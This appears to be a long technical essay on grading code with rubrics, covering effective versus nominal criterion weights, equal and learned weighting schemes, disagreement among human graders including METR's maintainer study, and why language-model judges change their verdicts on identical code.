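| Readability | 15% | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3% |
| Documentation | 15% | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9% |
| **Total** | 100% | **8.90** | **8.75** | **7.85** | **8.85** | 100% |

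The covariance between the bad-input scores and the totals is 0.806, and the variance of the totals is 0.184, so the effective weight of the bad-input scores is 0.20 × 0.806 / 0.184, or 88 percent. On this task, the rubric mainly measures the handling of bad input, although it appears to mainly measure correctness.

A criterion's effective weight depends on both the rubric and the set of programs being graded. If program C had miscounted the words and scored 4 for correctness, the effective weight of correctness would rise from 0 to 75 percent. The spread of scores also includes grading noise, so a criterion can gain effective weight because the grader scores it inconsistently.

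*Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) applies this definition to Colorado's ratings of 1,651 elementary and middle schools. The state gives 40 percent of the weight to students' achievement and 60 percent to their progress, which it considers the better sign of a good school. But achievement scores vary more between schools, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points against 16.2 for progress, and the two correlate at 0.52. These figures give effective weights of about 47 and 53 percent, so progress outweighs achievement by much less than the state intended.

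Shi and colleagues ran nine models in Claude Code, with nominal weights of 50, 35 and 15 percent for accuracy, code quality and user experience. The same calculation, using the average group scores, gives effective weights of about 54, 26 and 20 percent. User experience gains influence because the models differ more on it, with scores from 58.9 to 81.8, compared with 82.4 to 96.1 for code quality.

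A gap between nominal and effective weights does not prove that a rubric is faulty, because, as Shear and Nath point out, variance depends on the square of a weight. Two uncorrelated criteria with the same spread and nominal weights of 70 and 30 percent have effective weights of about 84 and 16 percent. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's own contribution to the variance is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. When criteria are correlated, the formula has to divide their shared variation between them, and another rule could divide it differently. The formula also assumes a weighted sum, so it does not work for a total with gates. A criterion that never varies contributes nothing to the variance of the total, whichever formula is used.

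### When different weights reverse the order

Someone who uses word counters on messy files might raise the weight for handling bad input from 20 to 30 percent and reduce readability and documentation to 10 percent each. A's total becomes 5.00 + 1.80 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 8.60, and B's becomes 5.00 + 2.70 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 9.00. B now wins by 0.40, although no verdict has changed.

A scores 3 points lower on bad input, 2 points higher on readability and 3 points higher on documentation. If *b*, *r* and *d* are the weights of these criteria, A's lead is 2*r* + 3*d* − 3*b*. If correctness stays at 50 percent and readability and documentation equally share the weight left after bad input, the lead is 1.25 − 5.5*b*. The ranking switches where this is zero, at a *b* of about 22.7 percent, which is less than three percentage points from the original weight.

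| Weight of bad input | Weight of readability and of documentation | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% each | 9.20 | 8.50 | A by 0.70 |
| 20% | 15% each | 8.90 | 8.75 | A by 0.15 |
| 30% | 10% each | 8.60 | 9.00 | B by 0.40 |
| 40% | 5% each | 8.30 | 9.25 | B by 0.95 |

A fair report of this comparison would give the range of weights its authors consider defensible, the lead at both ends of that range and the switching point. They should choose the range before they see the scores, so that they can't pick one to suit the result. Publishing the score for each criterion lets readers apply their own weights.

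When several weights are in doubt, a computer can draw many random sets of weights and count how often each program wins. With correctness fixed at 50 percent and every division of the other half equally likely, A wins 70 percent of the time. If the draws include only weights that give bad input at least as much weight as either readability or documentation, A wins 14 percent of the time. These percentages show how often A wins within the chosen range of weights, not the probability that A is the better program, so they mean little unless the report also gives the range.

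Some rankings don't depend on the weights. Program D scores at least as well as C on every criterion, so no set of positive weights can put C ahead. In the Claude Code results of Shi and colleagues, Fable 5 has the highest average in all three groups, so it would lead under any weighting of those averages. The order of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro does depend on the weights, because GPT-5.5 is ahead on accuracy and code quality but behind on user experience. If the other two weights kept the same ratio to each other, DeepSeek would overtake GPT-5.5 on the group averages when user experience counted for more than about 29 percent. The published weight is 15 percent, so GPT-5.5 stays ahead over a fairly wide range of weights.

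### The case for equal weights

A rubric's author might give every criterion the same weight because different weights are hard to justify. Psychologists found in the 1970s that equal weights work surprisingly well for prediction. Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome, such as graduate students' grades, from a handful of scores. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of the studies. The regression weights were fitted to one part of the data, and their correlations were calculated on another.

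| Outcome | Human judges | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and the regression weights three times out of four. Regression did better in the study of psychiatric patients, which had by far the largest sample (861 people). The two rows for grades cover the same 90 students, so they are not separate evidence.

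Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives a mathematical reason. Suppose *k* independent criteria predict an outcome, all variables have a variance of 1, and the best weight for each criterion is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If every criterion is instead weighted 0.5, each one loses explained variance equal to the squared difference between 0.5 and its best weight. The average loss is 1/48 per criterion, or *k*/48 in total. (Wainer's article has *k*/96, because the proof leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.) With three criteria, equal weights lose about 6 percent of the outcome's variance compared with perfect weights. Weights estimated from a sample also fit its chance patterns, which equal weights cannot do.

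The argument requires that a higher score on each criterion be a good sign, and the criteria should be positively correlated. Their scores also need the same spread, which means dividing each by its standard deviation before adding. Wainer also advises leaving out variables with very little influence. Dawes adds that a better score on one criterion must be a good sign whatever the other scores are. Gating faults break Dawes's condition, because better comments do not improve a program that deletes its input.

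Rubrics for code often fail to meet these conditions. Many include minor criteria, and few rubric writers equalise the spread of scores across criteria. This is impossible for correctness on an easy task where every program gets full marks, because the standard deviation is zero. If one program in a hundred lost a point through a grading mistake, equalising the spread would magnify that mistake.

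Equal weights also do better on average than in close comparisons. Dawes notes that for two uncorrelated scores with the same spread, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two totals still rank about one in five randomly chosen pairs of items in opposite orders. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, the totals have a correlation of 0.93 and rank about one pair in eight in opposite orders.

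### Giving more weight to important criteria

Yang, Pan and colleagues argue in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) that equal weights can reward the worse answer. In one of their examples, a chatbot is asked for the capital of France, and a wrong answer wins because its heading and friendly closing together earn more points than the correct fact. In another, a one-sided answer about longer opening hours beats a more informative one because three criteria reward the same recommendation. The Django rubric in which four criteria depended on one changed line has the same weakness.

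Their remedy has a language model decide, for each pair of criteria, which is more important for the task, or that neither is. The model answers twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. The method then fills a table of ratios. The entry for criteria *i* and *j* is a fixed number α if *i* is more important, 1/α if *j* is, and 1 otherwise. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, which is the set of weights whose ratios best fit the table in a particular mathematical sense. If the answers contradict each other too much, as when *i* is preferred to *j*, *j* to *l* and *l* to *i*, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

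For the word counters, suppose that correctness is judged more important than every other criterion, handling bad input more important than readability and documentation, and those two equally important. With α = 2, the weights are about 40, 28, 16 and 16 percent, and B beats A by only 0.02. With α = 1, all the weights are equal and A wins by 0.50, while a larger α favours B. The comparisons determine the order of importance, but someone still has to choose α, which sets how much more the important criteria count.

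Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of paired answers from chatbots and research assistants, measuring how often the answer that the benchmark labels as better got the higher total. GPT-4.1 set the weights, and every method used the same criteria and verdicts. Equal weights were right 73.0 percent of the time on average, and the new weights 75.7 percent. The largest gain, on precise instructions, was from 72.0 to 76.2 percent, and the smallest was from 80.5 to 81.8 percent. They chose α and the limit on contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results somewhat, although accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

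Asking GPT-4.1 directly for numerical weights gave 73.2 percent, barely better than equal weights. A method that used coarse importance levels reached 74.5 percent, and one that only reduced the weight of correlated criteria reached 74.7 percent. Simpler methods therefore provide much of the benefit.

An average gain of 2.7 percentage points also fits the older finding that moderate changes in weights usually matter little. The France example is an exception because it breaks Wainer's rule about leaving out trivial variables. For code, deleting minor criteria and merging overlapping ones before setting any weights may be an easier fix. Pairwise comparison takes *K*(*K* − 1) calls for *K* criteria, or 462 for a rubric with 22, though the resulting weights can be reused for every program written for the task. None of the six benchmarks is devoted to grading code, and a model may not know which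 criteria matter most in a particular project.

### Giving less weight to uncertain verdicts

The verdict on an important criterion can still be unreliable. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with the previous paper, gives less weight to verdicts that change when the instructions are reworded. The judge answers each yes-or-no criterion under six paraphrased instructions. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the size of the minority measures the judge's uncertainty.

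To turn the split into a weight, the method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that ranks a new case against cases with known answers. The researchers used about 2,000 verdicts with known answers. For each one, they measured the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). A new verdict's distance is measured from its own majority answer, and its weight is

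(1 + number of known cases with at least this distance) / (1 + number of known cases)

A unanimous verdict has a distance of zero, so its weight is 1. A four-to-two split has a distance of one third. If 300 of 2,000 known cases had a distance of at least one third, the split's weight would be 301/2,001, or about 0.15. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

If the new verdicts resemble the known ones, the method guarantees that the probability of a verdict being correct but having a weight of 0.05 or less is at most 5 percent. For any other threshold, the probability is likewise at most the threshold. The method offers no such guarantee against confident mistakes, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer six times gets full weight for it.

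The method beat equal weighting in all 15 combinations of three judges and five sets of paired answers. The largest gain was from 62.5 to 75.9 percent correct, and the smallest was from 80.3 to 81.8. Part of the improvement comes from asking the judge six times, since the majority verdicts with equal weights already reached 68.2 percent in the case with the largest gain.

On one benchmark, the choice of criteria mattered more than the weights. The three judges were right 78.0 to 80.3 percent of the time with equal weights and rubrics checked by people. They were right only 50.1 to 55.8 percent of the time, close to guessing, with rubrics written by a model, and the new weights added less than 1.5 percentage points.

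Pan and colleagues did not test the method on code, where it could cause two problems. It could give little weight to the properties that are hardest to judge, such as whether a program will be easy to extend, even though these may be the reason for using a rubric. The weights also differ from program to program, which can distort a comparison. With equal weights, a program that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75. If the fail is uncertain and has a weight of 0.15, while the other verdicts have a weight of 1, the score rises to 3/3.15, or 0.95. If one of the passes is the uncertain verdict instead, the score falls to 2.15/3.15, or 0.68. Two programs with the same verdicts could therefore get very different scores because the judge was uncertain about different criteria. For a criterion that matters, grading again or asking a second grader is safer than reducing its weight.

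## Why human graders disagree about the same code

Two people grading the same code often reach different verdicts. One may be stricter, interpret a criterion differently, or give more weight to certain qualities. One may also miss a bug that the other finds, or pay less attention late in the session. Graders even disagree with themselves when they grade the same program twice. These causes need different remedies, and averaging more grades helps with some more than others.

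### A study of 28 graders

The most detailed evidence on code comes from *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The graded code came from first-year students at King's College London, who extended a Java simulation of predators and prey. The task set some requirements, such as at least five species, but the students chose the animals, the design and some extra features. The 28 graders were third-year, master's and doctoral students at the same university. All were proficient in Java, but 21 had never graded before.

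The graders worked in seven groups of four. All four members of a group independently graded the same 40 assignments, in two batches of 20 two weeks apart. They used the course's rubric and gave each program a letter grade from F to A++ for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation. One assignment from the first batch reappeared in the second under a different number.

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Average change on regrading, in grade steps |
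|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 | 1.79 |
| Code elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 | 1.57 |

The two agreement statistics are averages over the seven groups. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, and no group reached that on any criterion. The highest alpha was 0.45, for correctness.

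Alpha is low partly because the grades were bunched, with only about a tenth of them below B−. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to bunching, shows less disagreement. Readability has the lowest alpha but the highest AC2, so the study does not show which criterion is hardest to agree on. The gaps between grades were still large enough to matter to a student. For programs of middling quality, a group's highest and lowest grades were usually at least three steps apart, which is the distance from B+ to C+.

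Each of the 28 graders graded one program twice, and six noticed the duplicate. Of the 22 who did not, all but one changed at least one of its four grades the second time. Yet 24 of the 28 said in interviews that they had graded consistently. One regraded program is too little to rate any individual grader.

### Severity, wording and priorities

Medical schools call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, estimated the severity of 1,259 examiners in a clinical examination for doctors. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, examiner severity accounted for 12 percent of the variability in that examination. In another examination, which tested communication skills, it accounted for 44 percent, over four times as much as the students' ability.

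Differences in graders' severity cancel out when each grader grades programs from all the systems, but they distort a comparison when harsh graders grade most of one system's programs and lenient graders grade most of another's.

Messer and colleagues give a student program as an example of hawks and doves, meaning strict and lenient graders. Four graders gave it a D, C−, B+ and A+ for correctness. The program opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. The two graders who gave low grades objected to the windows, while the other two paid more attention to the extra features. But one program isn't enough to show that a grader is strict in general. These graders may have had different priorities, in which case the hawks on this program could be doves on another.

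The rubric was also ambiguous. For correctness, it assigned a D to a program that fails on "some" inputs and a C to one that works on "the majority", so a program that fails on a fifth of its inputs fits both descriptions. Graders agreed most often on an F, typically for programs that did not run or contained no student work.

Experts also interpret categories differently. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers classified 60 comments from an AI code reviewer, for example by whether a comment identified a known bug. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. People seem to agree more when they can check a factual question against records. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), annotators used patches and execution logs to decide whether a model judge's verdicts were correct. A second researcher checked 48 of these cases blind and found one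 discrepancy.

Graders sometimes disagree because they did not grade exactly the same files. Another student program in the King's College study got F, F, A and A+ for correctness. The researchers had accidentally added files that stopped it from compiling, and they told the graders to delete them. The two graders who gave an F probably didn't delete them.

### Missed bugs and the order of reading

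Graders who share standards will still disagree if only one of them notices a fault. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two bugs in a change to five Java files and had 106 people, mostly software developers, review it. One bug denied some customers a discount, and the other overcharged British customers for shipping. Of the reviewers, 52 found the discount bug, 50 found the shipping bug and 30 found neither. If two reviewers each have an even chance of finding a bug, they will disagree half the time about whether it exists.

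The order of the files mattered for one of the bugs. When the file with the discount bug came first, 61 percent of reviewers found the bug, compared with 36 percent when the file came last. For the shipping bug the figures were 52 and 43 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Reviewers may have been getting tired or running out of working memory, but the experiment did not measure either directly. Over 70 percent of reviewers believed the position of the bugs had made no difference.

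Graders who assess several programs in a row could be affected in the same way. Randomizing the order separately for each grader prevents one system's programs from always coming last.

### Inconsistency with oneself

In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in two older collections of readability ratings. The raters, mostly students, had scored short pieces of Java from 1 to 5. The researchers drew 384 pairs of snippets from each collection. For each pair, they took one person's ratings of both snippets and looked for anything in the code that could explain the two ratings. They found no explanation for 32 percent of the pairs in one collection and 23 percent in the other.

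This is weaker evidence than a hidden duplicate would provide, because the snippets in a pair were different and a rater may have had a reason that the researchers overlooked. The researchers initially disagreed on 6 percent of the pairs in one collection and 15 percent in the other. Still, some differences that look like personal taste are probably noise.

### The maintainers in METR's study

METR's March 2026 study found that professionals disagreed about whether to accept the same code. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI systems and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted each patch or requested changes without being told where it came from. They accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68 percent).

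Many of these rejections were close calls. The maintainers also estimated each patch's progress towards being ready to merge, and the human patches averaged 90 percent. When the decision is yes or no, a small difference in standards can produce opposite verdicts. The projects' standards may also have changed since the original merge, and the maintainers worked without the usual automated checks. Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study cannot separate these causes.

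METR uses the 68 percent to correct for noise, dividing each system's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a system's patches, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50 percent. To see what this assumes, let *g* be the share of the system's patches that are good, *s* the probability that a maintainer accepts a good patch, and *f* the probability that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The acceptance rate *a* is then

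*a* = *gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*

and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This reduces to METR's division if *f* is 0 and *s* is 0.68, which means that maintainers never accept a bad patch and wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. All 47 human patches must also have been good, since otherwise some of the rejections would have been correct. The table shows how the result changes for a system with an acceptance rate of 34 percent. All the rates except METR's are invented.

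| Acceptance rate for good AI patches | Acceptance rate for bad AI patches | Share of the system's patches that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (METR's assumption) | 0% (METR's assumption) | 50% |
| 55% | 0% | 62% |
| 76% | 0% | 45% |
| 68% | 10% | 41% |
| 55% | 10% | 53% |

METR hid the source of each patch, but AI-written code can have a recognisable style, and maintainers who dislike it might reject good AI patches more often. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers of real projects had closed contributions because the code looked AI-written or because the maintainers opposed AI contributions on principle. If METR's maintainers had a similar bias, the division makes the AI systems look worse than they are.

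The human patches may not all have been good, which would lower the AI system's corrected rate. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 proposed changes and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant factor in whether a change was merged, so a past merge doesn't depend only on the quality of the code. If a tenth of the human patches deserved rejection, and the maintainers rejected all of those, they accepted about 76 percent of the good ones, and the AI system's corrected rate would be 45 percent instead of 50.

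The corrected 50 percent is also uncertain because the correction uses only 47 human patches. Maintainers accepted 32 of them, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 54 to 80 percent for the true acceptance rate, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 43 to 63 percent. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. It is safer to read the 50 percent as meaning that maintainers accept the system's patches half as often as human ones, which assumes nothing about which verdicts were right.

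METR's main finding, that test results overstate how many AI patches are fit to merge, is less fragile. On average, systems' test pass rates were 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction and 24 points higher after it. Maintainers accepted only about a third to a half as many AI patches as passed the tests. If all the patches that passed were good, maintainers would have wrongly rejected between half and two thirds of the good AI patches, compared with at most 32 percent of the human ones.

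### How well the remedies work

A shared rubric does not guarantee agreement, since the King's College graders had one and still disagreed. More specific criteria probably help. The two engineers who graded attempts for sudo L7 used detailed criteria, with notes on what should count, and agreed on 85 percent of verdicts. However, they were also far more experienced than the King's College students, and percentage agreement is not comparable with alpha, so the two studies do not show how much of the difference is due to the rubric.

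The best evidence on training comes from statistics teaching. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024) reports on four undergraduates and an instructor who scored short written answers as 0, 1 or 2. On the first day they had only a model solution and spoken advice, and their agreement (AC2) was 0.688. After a week of practice, discussion and rubric writing, they graded new answers with a detailed expert rubric, and AC2 rose to 0.784. Ten weeks later it was 0.778.

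The training and the better rubric were introduced at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. Three of the undergraduates' scores moved closer to the instructor's, but those of the most experienced undergraduate, which had started closest, did not. The graders also remained inconsistent with themselves. When they rescored the same answers after ten weeks, their weighted kappas (a version of kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily) ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. The instructor, who had helped write the rubric, had the highest kappa.

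Training does not always change how people grade. In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021), physics teaching assistants took a 15-week course that included grading with a rubric, and the scores they gave barely changed. Experience alone may not help much either. At King's College, graders with up to a year of experience agreed with each other no better than beginners did.

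Having several people grade each program reduces random error. If one grader's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For *Vision2Code* (2026), four people rated 180 outputs from models that write code to reproduce images. A single rater's reliability was 0.753, and the four-person average had a reliability of 0.924, as the formula predicts. The gain is much less useful when agreement starts low. If we take the King's College alpha for correctness as *r*, four graders would reach only 0.53, and it would take 15 graders to reach 0.80. For readability, it would take more than 80.

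Averaging also handles missed bugs badly. If only one of two graders finds a serious bug, the average deducts only half the penalty, even though the bug is there. It is better for graders to work separately, pool the faults they found, and then settle the scores. If each grader has a 50 percent chance of finding a given bug, the chance that at least one finds it is 75 percent with two independent graders and 94 percent with four.

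Adjudication, in which graders discuss a disagreement or a third person decides, takes time, so some studies reserve it for large gaps. In *SWE-chat* (2026), two people rated the success of sessions with coding agents. The researchers averaged the two ratings unless they differed by more than 20 points, in which case the raters agreed on a score.

An adjudicated score can look more certain than it is. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.20 before adjudication on whether a reviewer's objection went beyond the purpose of a change. Publishing only the final labels would have hidden this disagreement, so researchers should report agreement before any discussion.

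Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2020), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, studied four projects from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities. Between 15 and 37 percent of patches with several reviews received both positive and negative scores on the same version. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the projects still merged 71 percent of the patches on average. Professional code review relies heavily on discussion, but authors can also revise a patch until the objections disappear. A grader has to score the program as it stands, so the high merge rate doesn't show that discussion would bring graders to agree.

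### When disagreement is not an error

Some disagreements persist even when everyone knows the same facts. Hirao and colleagues describe a Qt patch that one reviewer approved and another blocked because it did not cover enough. The reviewers argued about its scope for five days without agreeing, and the patch's author later abandoned it. Neither reviewer was necessarily wrong, since it is reasonable to prefer either a small fix now or a complete one later.

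The experts in *BigCodeArena* (2025) ran pairs of programs and chose the one they preferred. They agreed on 83.2 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.67. In many of the pairs they disagreed on, both programs worked but differed in how they handled input, worded error messages or interacted with the user.

What people want from code depends partly on where they work. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), Java developers of varying experience barely agreed about readability, with an alpha of 0.14 overall and only 0.16 in the advanced group. In a follow-up, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), developers who all contributed regularly to a single codebase mostly showed moderate to good agreement. Working together may have given them a shared standard, but a company may also hire people with similar views.

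To tell error from preference, a researcher can show graders what they overlooked and later have them regrade the program blind. A verdict is an error if the grader withdraws it after learning of a missed bug or rereading the rubric. It is noise if it changes for no reason on the second grading. It is a legitimate preference if the grader repeats it and can explain it by a priority that the rubric leaves open. The King's College graders' grades for elegance, readability and documentation changed less than their grades for correctness, which Messer and colleagues suggest may reflect settled personal preferences.

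Averaging graders' scores can hide legitimate differences in preference. If half the graders give a word counter's documentation 10 because it explains everything, and half give it 4 because it is too long, the average is 7, the same as if everyone had found it fairly good. When the code is for a particular team, its members are the right graders, and their priorities should be in the rubric before grading starts. For a wider audience, separate results for each group of users are more informative, because one system may be better for people who want brief code and another for those who want thorough explanations.

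## Why a model judge changes its verdict on identical code

A model judge can pass a program on one call and fail it on the next, even with the same code, rubric and instructions. Part of this variation comes from sampling, a random step in how models produce text. Some variation remains when sampling is off, and researchers have measured its effects better than they have explained its causes.

### Sampling

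A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the software picks a token with a probability of 30 percent three times in ten. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one.

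Judges often write an explanation before the verdict, and each word affects the words that follow. A judge grading a word-counting program may pass it if the explanation happens to start with the program's clear error messages, but fail the same program if the explanation starts with its crash on an empty file.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model judged every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and ten times at zero. The average share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3 percent at a temperature of 1 to 2.8 percent at zero for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Coding, which had only three tasks, was among the least stable categories at a temperature of 1, with 39 and 22 percent of the two models' respective verdicts against the majority. The order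 of the answers also varied between trials, so position may explain some of the changes.

### Suspected causes at temperature zero

Rounding is probably the main reason a model judge changes its verdict on identical code. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, a compact number format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough that adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.008. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the total rounds back to 1 each time.

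The order of the sums can depend on other people's requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch affects how the processor divides its sums. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying results to changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, rather than to the older explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes the operations behind the older explanation as uncommon in current models.

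According to *The Unseen Variable*, an outside summary of the lab's work, one model gave 80 different answers when the lab sent it the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent in one run and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent, and the two answers differed from that word on.

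Hardware and routing may also change the verdict. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how different generations of graphics processors add numbers in different ways, so the result may change when a provider sends the request to another machine. In mixture-of-experts models, routing sends each token to only some of the model's components, called experts. Experts have limited capacity, so the choice of expert can depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

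Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On easy programming problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points in the 16-bit format BF16, but less than 0.4 points in a more precise 32-bit format. Rounding can therefore change what a model writes. But these models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, and the researchers controlled the machines.

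Users of a commercial judge can't see the batches, hardware or routing, so they can measure how often verdicts change but can't tell why. People who run their own judge have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that gives the same output for the same input. The mode makes the model about 34 percent slower on average. It works with sampling if the user fixes the seed of the random number generator.

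### Four judges and ten reruns

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much verdicts vary at temperature zero when the judge's version stays the same. The principal judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. All four ran on Google's cloud platform. The study generated answers from ten candidate models once, then had the judges grade the same answers ten times.

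The prompts came from three general benchmarks, not a collection of code. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10.

The flip rate is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so if a judge prefers one answer *a* times and the other 10 − *a* times, the flip rate for that comparison is *a*(10 − *a*)/45. A nine-to-one split gives a flip rate of 20 percent, and an even split gives 56 percent. Yagubyan's measure, the share of verdicts against the majority, gives 10 and 50 percent for the same splits, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

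| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Change of leader, MT-Bench | Top three changed, Arena-Hard | Top five changed, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | no result | 14.71% | 0% | 53% |

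The MT-Bench column shows how often the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs, counting changes to or from a tie. The last two columns show how often two runs put different models in the top group, given as a range when the result depends on how ties are broken.

Gemini's verdict changed at least once in 12.5 percent of Arena-Hard comparisons. The flip rate within that group was 39.6 percent, which makes the overall rate about 5 percent. A rate of roughly 40 percent within the group is not distinctive to Gemini. All four judges were between 34 and 41 percent, and the rate would be 40.7 percent if every split from one-to-nine to nine-to-one were equally common. The judges differed mainly in how often their verdicts changed at all.

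Individual flips had little effect on Gemini's ranking of the models because they largely cancelled out. If there are no ties, judge noise gives a model's win rate a standard deviation of √(*f*/2*N*), where *f* is the flip rate and *N* is the number of comparisons. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, that is √(0.0494/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The same models made up its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. Lower down, two Llama models with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent swapped places in four of the ten runs.

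Whether a judge's top group changed between runs probably had more to do with how close the models were at the cutoff than with how often the judge changed its verdicts. Ayyagari calls the two Sonnet models the noisier judges and notes that their top groups changed between runs. But on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about as often as Gemini did, and Sonnet 4.6 changed them less often. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five changed in at least 36 percent of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. All four judges kept the same model in first place throughout.

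*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports similar instability in leading models, which changed 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts when they repeated a judgement at temperature zero or received a random string with the prompt.

### How stored answers hide variation

A cache can make an unstable judge look perfectly consistent. Some services and grading programs store the response to a request and return it when they receive the same request again. Ten reruns then produce ten copies of one verdict, so the measured flip rate is zero.

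Partial caching is harder to notice. Suppose the true flip rate is 5 percent, but five of ten runs return the same stored response. Ten of the 45 pairs of runs then agree automatically, and the measured rate falls to about 3.9 percent.

Ayyagari did not disable caching. The judges' verdicts varied, so a cache can't have answered every repeated request, but partial caching could have lowered the flip rates. If it affected some judges more than others, it could also explain part of the roughly fortyfold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. The safest solution is to turn off response caching. Adding a meaningless string to each request prevents exact cache matches, but then the prompts are no longer identical.

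### Repeated verdicts on code

The most direct evidence on code comes from Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*. They used 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, which were programs, repairs to faulty programs, or tests. Three judges each chose the better answer twice, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. The table shows how often the two verdicts matched.

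| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (version not named) | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
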